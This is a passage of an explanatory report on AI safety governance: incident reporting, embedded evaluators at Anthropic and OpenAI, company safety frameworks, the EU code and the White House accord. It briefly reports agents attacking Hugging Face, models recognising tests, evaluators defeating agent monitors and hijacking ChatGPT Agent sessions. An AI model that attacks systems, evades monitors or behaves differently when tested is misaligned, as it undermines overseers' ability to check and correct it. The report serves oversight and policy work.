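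In cybersecurity, companies in the same industry run information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that detects an attack sends the technical signs of it to the banking centre, which passes them to other members, often without naming the bank. A 2015 American law protects companies from lawsuits over threat information they share in the approved way, and restricts how regulators can use it. Congress gave the law an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in 2025.

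Results have been mixed. A 2024 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of warnings shared through the government's automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. Legal protection alone evidently doesn't keep companies or agencies taking part.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is more like these centres than like NASA's system, since it lets competitors exchange technical information and has no neutral public body to receive reports. This suits attacks from outside, where the reporting company is the victim. In most of the 2026 incidents, the reporting company was responsible for the attacker, so it had far more to fear from being candid. NASA's system was built to solve this problem.

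In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). An SC Media commentary also calls for a common way to describe incidents and a place to share them, anonymously if necessary.

### What Australia's review recommends

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident and accepted them all, but didn't release the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the three that matter most for reporting. The review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents by AI agents within a fixed time, and explore protections for people who report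 incidents and near misses. It also recommended considering new criminal penalties, including for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that Australia's AI review does not create a new duty. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and have a regulator enforce it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

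The proposals combine protection for reporting with punishment for misconduct, and the two could conflict. A company that fears prosecution for failing to prevent harm has a strong reason not to describe that harm in writing. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, favours criminal liability for the people in charge because he thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. He may be right about fines, but personal liability would also make executives more nervous about reporting incidents, unless hiding them carried a heavier penalty.

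"Limited use" protections could reduce the conflict by restricting how authorities use what a company voluntarily discloses. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding them, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the prime minister's announcement of the planned law didn't mention them.

The law will also have to define an incident. The Frontier Model Forum wants precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, and would leave near misses to voluntary sharing so that minor reports don't bury the serious ones. Volume is a concern. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. But the Forum's members would have to obey the rules, so they also have an interest in narrow definitions. Australia's deputy prime minister called the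 Medicare incident "relatively minor", and a law that covered only serious harm might not have required OpenAI to report it.

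## How far can outsiders see inside an AI company?

A company that reports an accident decides what to include, so rivals and the public can check its account only if someone from outside sees the evidence. Askell and colleagues argue that some openness is necessary for trust, but that full openness is rarely called for and wouldn't guarantee accountability. They suggest milder measures, such as explaining release decisions, letting visitors into the lab and paying outsiders to find faults. They also point out that some opponents of strict rules on autonomous weapons say nobody could reliably monitor compliance. AI companies could use the same excuse to oppose strict rules on AI.

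Opening up step by step, as they recommend, also limits what a lab can lose. Suppose a lab would lose $50 million if it opened its safety records and its rival didn't. If the two labs each open a tenth of their records at a time, and stop as soon as the other does, neither risks much more than $5 million.

### What each level of access reveals

An evaluator can work with anything from a public chatbot to a desk inside the company:

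| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The finished product with its safeguards | Whether ordinary users can get harmful help | Unreleased models, and abilities behind the safeguards |
| Special testing access | A model before release, or with some safeguards off | Dangerous abilities, and weak safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
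| Inner workings | The model's private reasoning, or the numbers that make up the trained model | Signs that the model hides its abilities or recognises tests | Whether the company acts on the results |
| Documents and staff | Unredacted risk reports and answers to questions | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions | Records nobody mentions |
| Employee-like access | Internal systems, office space and everyday conversation | Whether daily practice matches written policy | Anything off limits, or more than the team has time to read |

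METR has worked at most of these levels. It evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but assessed GPT-5 in partnership with OpenAI. In March 2026, one of its researchers finished a three-week attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities that testing through a public chatbot would not have revealed.

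Testing just before release also comes too late for some dangers. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal, so pre-release testing might never have covered them.

### Government testers

The American government's testing centre signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it worked with its British counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their full release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. Since the agreements of May 2026, the centre has had arrangements with most of the leading American labs.

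Government testers often see more than the public product. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given Britain's institute versions of its models without the usual safeguards, along with the private reasoning of the system that monitors for biological misuse. The British testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. They could take over the agent's session about half the time by combining these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

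Outside testers also need to keep some information from companies. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for guarantees that companies won't log the institute's tests, because a developer could train its next model on them. The institute therefore has to share enough for a company to trust its findings and fix the problems, without revealing its whole method.

Governments can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a non-profit can't get. But the British and American testers rely on companies to give them access voluntarily, and by November 2026 the American centre was no longer publishing its research. A company may still fix the problems the centre finds, but its rivals won't hear about it, so they have no more reason to trust the company than before.

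### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside a company and have lasting access to its systems and people. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

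Reuters reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. This may matter more than the hardware, because staff can mention documents that the evaluators wouldn't know to ask for.

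Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture (the design of its neural network) remain off limits. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but architecture can affect safety. An evaluator would want to know, for example, whether a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. But it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. If METR calls a redaction unjustified, readers can at least treat the rest of the report more cautiously.

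When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a review of another risk report, for which METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. These terms are far better than METR's early ones. It once had to clarify that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an "audit", because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and wasn't providing meaningful oversight.

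Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None yet |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has wanted to do this sort of work for years. One of its staff, commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, wrote that SecureBio would like to test models before release and would welcome a government mandate to allow it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. A trial period is sensible when an evaluator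 is new to a company's systems, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

### Accenture's other business

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would test its models, attack their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. The two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

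Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude-based services and said they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging report from Faculty could hurt its parent's sales.

This conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026, which says an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company it evaluates. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, could easily meet Anthropic's standard and still fail the Forum's. The Forum's standard is better here, because a firm can want to keep a valuable partner even if it could survive without that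 partner. A rival lab would have good reason to trust METR's findings over Faculty's, even if Faculty's technical work is excellent.

### What the other companies have arranged

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's known arrangements have been narrower, consisting of visits with a set task. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps. On 22 October METR published the results of another job, in which one employee from each organization spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for detecting misbehaving agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

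Google, Meta and xAI have supported outside evaluation in principle. The Forum's letter links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and others as signs that companies want embedded evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg has backed independent evaluators. All three companies signed the White House accord, which calls for external auditors or evaluators but doesn't explain how they should work. Google DeepMind and Meta have taken part in METR's pilot risk assessments, and xAI has given METR access to its models. These steps fall short of published terms like Anthropic's, so by December 2026 METR's place at Anthropic was the clearest example of an embedded evaluator at any of these companies.

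Since the October announcement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of automating AI research. METR had started this series of reviews well before its staff were embedded, so the reviews are weak evidence of what embedding adds. A better test will be whether METR publishes something that Anthropic hadn't already chosen to write about.

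### Who controls the report?

Two days before the METR announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened, at least with some evaluators.

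Anthropic replied that Reuters' account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

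The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who works at two labs could carry an idea from one to the other without meaning to. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. But staff may say less to evaluators if a colleague is watching. If the ban on working at two labs applied to whole organisations, METR could serve only one lab at a time, and nobody could compare several labs from the inside. Applying it to individuals would protect most of the same secrets and still let METR send a separate team to each lab.

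METR proposed its own terms the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits on its access. The signatories of the Forum's letter go further. They want several evaluators at each company, direct contact with the board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. They also want a time limit on any redactions, so that a company can't delay a report indefinitely by arguing over its wording. More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October.

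Formal rights don't remove every pressure on outside investigators. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's feedback had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report, but that they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from OpenAI's redactions. They also admitted that some of their decisions were influenced by a worry about deterring companies from inviting investigators after future accidents. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for companies to take part, but a lab needs such comparisons to decide whether to trust a rival.

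### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case. The dispute is about what employees may tell an evaluator.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

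Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

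OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

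The public evidence can't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published details of the violations, and thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company alluded to a further breach of trust without saying whether it had told the employees what the breach was. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. The monitoring study published on 22 October suggests that it hadn't cut ties by then, although much of the work may predate the dismissals.

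Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees now know that two colleagues who worked with METR lost their jobs, and that the two say they were told it was because of their contact with outsiders. A cautious engineer might answer METR's questions but volunteer nothing. Companies could reduce this fear with a written rule that lists what staff can't tell an evaluator and allows everything else.

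### Who pays the evaluators, and who chooses them?

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. This is about seven times the American testing centre's reported yearly budget, but the comparison overstates METR's yearly funding if donors have spread the money over several years.

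Evaluators that refuse the labs' money avoid one conflict of interest but may still have another. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum belong to one network, built largely with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many donors worry about human extinction. People also move between the labs, the funders and the evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, who runs the standards group Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy.

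Bak-Coleman's point about people changing jobs would apply to almost any new technical field, since few people understand frontier models without having worked near them. His point about money is more troubling. If donors care mostly about catastrophe, evaluators may study escaped agents thoroughly and neglect discrimination or fraud. But the Forum's letter has signatories from beyond that network, including Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial bias in facial recognition, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The signatories also ask for evaluators with different viewpoints, which would help correct the bias Bak-Coleman describes.

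The more serious weakness is that each company picks its own evaluator. Suppose a company that prefers a quiet launch can choose between an evaluator that discloses nine in ten serious problems and one that discloses five in ten. It will choose the second, and the first will learn that candour loses access. This can happen even if the company pays neither of them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, whether or not anyone says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

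An independent body could assign evaluators instead, and a common fund could pay them regardless of what they found. But there are too few experienced evaluators to give that body much choice. Evaluators need staff who understand frontier models, and the labs can usually pay those people more. They also have to protect secrets worth stealing. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had reached no sensitive information, but each evaluator with employee-like access gives hackers another way to reach a lab's secrets.

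### What tests can prove

An honest evaluator with full access may still be unable to say that a model is safe. If the evaluator runs 1,000 trials and the model never does anything dangerous, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, assuming the trials are independent and resemble real use. A popular agent might perform a million such tasks, so that result still allows for up to about 3,000 dangerous failures. To lower that limit to three, the evaluator would need about a million trials without a dangerous failure.

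Real trials are less informative still, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Agents are especially difficult to test. A July 2026 guide to good practice by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, notes that tests of agents raise extra questions about their reliability, the software around the model and the closed environment in which the test runs, but refers readers to other documents for detailed answers. The incidents of 2026 showed that closed environments can fail.

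Tests for biological danger are hard to interpret for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch considered these the only tests whose published results readers could clearly interpret, because the companies revealed too little about the others. But a model that can answer written questions about viruses may not be able to guide a novice through laboratory work, where much of the difficulty is practical.

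Evaluators can therefore report a danger with more confidence than they can rule one out, since one successful break-in proves that an agent can break in. Evaluators can also check some things without making a forecast, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept complete records and fixed the faults it found. These checks may be enough for rivals deciding whether to cooperate, because cooperation here refers to what a company invests in safety.

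### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. In their daily work, both read internal documents, talk to staff and look for problems before they become disasters.

Bank examiners have much more power than METR. A bank can't choose its examiners, refuse to show them its books or make them leave. If they find unsafe practices, the regulator can order changes, impose fines and even remove executives. METR can publish its findings, which may embarrass Anthropic but doesn't oblige it to do anything. Banks also pay for much of their own supervision through fees to regulators, but these fees threaten independence less than voluntary payments would, because banks can't withhold them.

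METR's position is better for the public than a bank examiner's in one respect, because METR can publish what it finds. Bank examiners' findings are usually confidential, so customers may learn of a problem only when the bank fails.

METR's six-person team is also small compared with the teams that examine large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that bank examiners have rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents and would leave some unread. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and says the real test is whether the team grows as the models become more capable. His employer sells security services, but simple arithmetic also suggests a heavy workload.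 If 600 researchers each produced one relevant document a week, the six METR employees would have 100 each to read.

Legal power and more staff would not be enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that its supervisors had not understood how serious the problems were and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator can fail in the same way if it records a problem but nobody has to respond by a fixed date.

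### Four levels of assurance

Two companies can both claim that outsiders have "independently evaluated" their models even if one evaluator spent a week with a chatbot and the other spent a year inside the company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has proposed a scale to distinguish such cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an outsider can justifiably be after an audit.

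At level 1, auditors examine specific systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company gives them. This is close to the best outside testing that AI companies had accepted when the paper appeared in January 2026. At levels 2 and 3, auditors see more confidential information, examine the whole organisation as well as its models, and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them, and the results would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for all frontier companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

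The missing transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation show why the higher levels are harder. METR and Redwood noticed the gaps and asked for the rest, and there is no sign that OpenAI was hiding anything. But a company that wanted to deceive them could have removed records without leaving an obvious gap. To catch that, auditors would need to compare the files the company handed over with a source it couldn't edit, such as tamper-proof logs from the data centre. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond level 1, but employee-like access doesn't reach level 4 by itself, because even employees can be working from incomplete records.

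## What common safety standards exist or are planned?

An auditor who learns that a company tested a model for a week before releasing it needs a standard to judge whether a week was enough. Comparing the company with its rivals requires a standard that applies to all of them. Cooperation also depends on a common standard, because companies that disagree about how much safety work is acceptable can each sincerely accuse the others of defecting.

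### What a usable standard contains

Rules on lead in drinking water are a simple example. The risk is lead poisoning. A laboratory tests water from the tap, and the World Health Organization recommends a threshold of 10 micrograms per litre. If a country enforces such a limit, a supplier that exceeds it has to act, perhaps by replacing old pipes, and a regulator checks the result.

A safety standard for AI needs the same five parts. For help with cyberattacks, they might be:

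- **Risk:** criminals with little skill use the model to break into a power company.
- **Test:** the model tries to break into 20 simulated company networks without human help.
- **Threshold:** it succeeds on five of them.
- **Safeguard:** the developer offers the model's hacking abilities only to vetted customers and protects the model from theft.
- **Check:** an outside evaluator repeats the test and tries to get around the safeguards.

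The numbers are invented to illustrate how much each part matters. If one lab set its threshold at five networks and another at ten, the first would restrict a model that broke into seven and the second would release it to everyone, even though both had followed their safety policies.

Safety requirements also have to be introduced in a workable order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the list of obligations in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including third-party audits and comparable reports, "is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". If a law required audits before anyone had settled the tests, auditors would have little to apply.

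### One risk in three company policies

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for help with biological weapons, but they treat cyberattacks very differently:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Responsible Scaling Policy (version of February 2026) | Preparedness Framework (version of April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework (version of September 2025) |
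| **Trigger for cyberattacks** | No formal threshold | *High:* the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses by itself. *Critical:* it does so against many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | *Critical capability level:* the model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale |
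| **Required safeguards** | None fixed in advance | *High:* strong safeguards before release and better protection against theft. *Critical:* a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A written case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and protection against most opportunistic professional hackers |
| **Who decides** | Company leadership | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

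OpenAI uses the word "critical" for the higher of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses it for its only level, which is closer to OpenAI's "High". If both companies announced that a model had not reached a critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI's statement would rule out much less.

The two triggers also differ in that OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much harm the model would add. If criminals could already automate certain attacks with other tools, a model that automated the same attacks might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Added harm is arguably closer to what the public cares about, but measuring it requires a forecast of what criminals will do, and outsiders can't easily check that forecast.

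Google DeepMind tries to act before a model reaches a threshold by setting an earlier alert level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025, the company said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards. The alert gives the company time to prepare, unless the next model is so much better that it goes straight to the threshold.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, and gave access to selected organisations that could use it to fix software. Anthropic did this even though its policy looks the weakest in the table, so a lab can be strict without a formal threshold. But its rivals couldn't have predicted the decision from the policy, and they can't use the policy to predict what Anthropic would do with the next model.

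At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI is candid about competitive pressure in this clause, which means that one careless company could lead another to lower its standards. A minimum standard that applied to both companies would remove the reason for the clause.

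### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft, to report their abilities and limits, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments set no thresholds, so a company could run the tests and release the model whatever the results.

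At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if the company couldn't keep the risk below that level. The group was unusually broad and included Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. But every company chose its own thresholds, so policies as different as the three in the table can all be consistent with the Seoul commitments.

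### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has the common standard with the most legal force. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. Developers don't have to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

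Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still covers Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Their developers have to assess at least four risks:

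- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

A developer divides each risk into levels, decides which levels are acceptable, and explains its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. It also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or that it couldn't find anyone qualified.

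The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when a developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 29 days after its security team recorded it. The limit would have been five days if the break-in had happened at a European agency and counted as serious. It might not have qualified, since Australian officials at first rated it as low impact.

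The code supplies three of the five parts of a standard: defined risks, a duty to test and an authority that checks compliance. It lets the companies set most of the thresholds. Google and OpenAI can therefore both comply with different thresholds for cyberattacks, although the AI Office can see each company's threshold and ask for the reasoning behind it.

### Certifying how a company is run

Other standards cover a company's procedures without limiting its models. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, lists what an organisation needs to manage AI responsibly, such as assigned responsibilities, regular risk assessments, records and a way to correct mistakes. An accredited auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

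The standard suits hospitals and banks as well as AI labs, so it doesn't set a limit on a model's hacking ability. A lab could assess the danger, record its decision to release a model, and keep its certificate even if the release was reckless. The certificate is still useful to evaluators, because a company with good records is much easier to audit.

Certifying the models themselves is harder. Eswatini's national standards authority plans to use ISO/IEC 42001 and a companion guide to risk management in a new AI testing centre. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the centre can offer certification only once it has validated assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The largest labs and governments also lack some of these.

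### A standards authority run by the industry

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI that would test the most powerful systems before release. He thought the industry should provide most of its funding, because it would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

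Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. Its members fund it, but brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules.

The AI version may have neither of these features. The three companies first wanted a public-private body, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a summary of The Information's report, writes that the process stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic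 plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the process stalled because the draft order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have listened to the two executives.

By late September the companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would:

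- support third-party testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set the qualifications for independent auditors
- decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation

These functions would fill many of the gaps in the company frameworks. If SAFA defined one threshold for cyberattacks, "critical" could no longer have two different meanings. Common qualifications for auditors would make it harder for a company to choose an undemanding auditor.

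The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The American government's testing centre already does some of this work, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up and proposed supplementing its tests. Two testers could catch more faults than one, but a company could also publicise whichever result was more flattering.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive of the planned standards body. He advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and had been a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. Both have rare expertise, but Barnes would be advising a body that sets the qualifications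 for evaluators like her own organisation. The companies had not yet contacted some of the candidates, so the list may have been little more than a set of ideas.

Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. This may be reasonable if their models are less dangerous. But SAFA would also decide which models are dangerous enough to test, and its founders would be three of the companies with the most to gain or lose from that decision. Stan notes that the plan doesn't set out any enforcement powers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the approach, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new organisation.

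The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed in October that SAFA had already launched, but neither the three companies nor any established news outlet appears to have confirmed this by early December, so it is safest to treat SAFA as a plan.

### What the White House accord asks for

The American government has tried several voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a scheme for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Early in August the White House discussed the rules with the leading companies but didn't publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration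 to release the framework, partly because Congress was working on its own rules. Secrecy may be justified for test questions, since a developer could train its model to answer them, but it is much harder to defend for the rules, because a small lab can't prepare for requirements it hasn't seen.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is public and fits on one page. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes. It commits each company to four layers of control. On 3 December Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for them, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement:

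| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
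| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it a "nonbinding accord".

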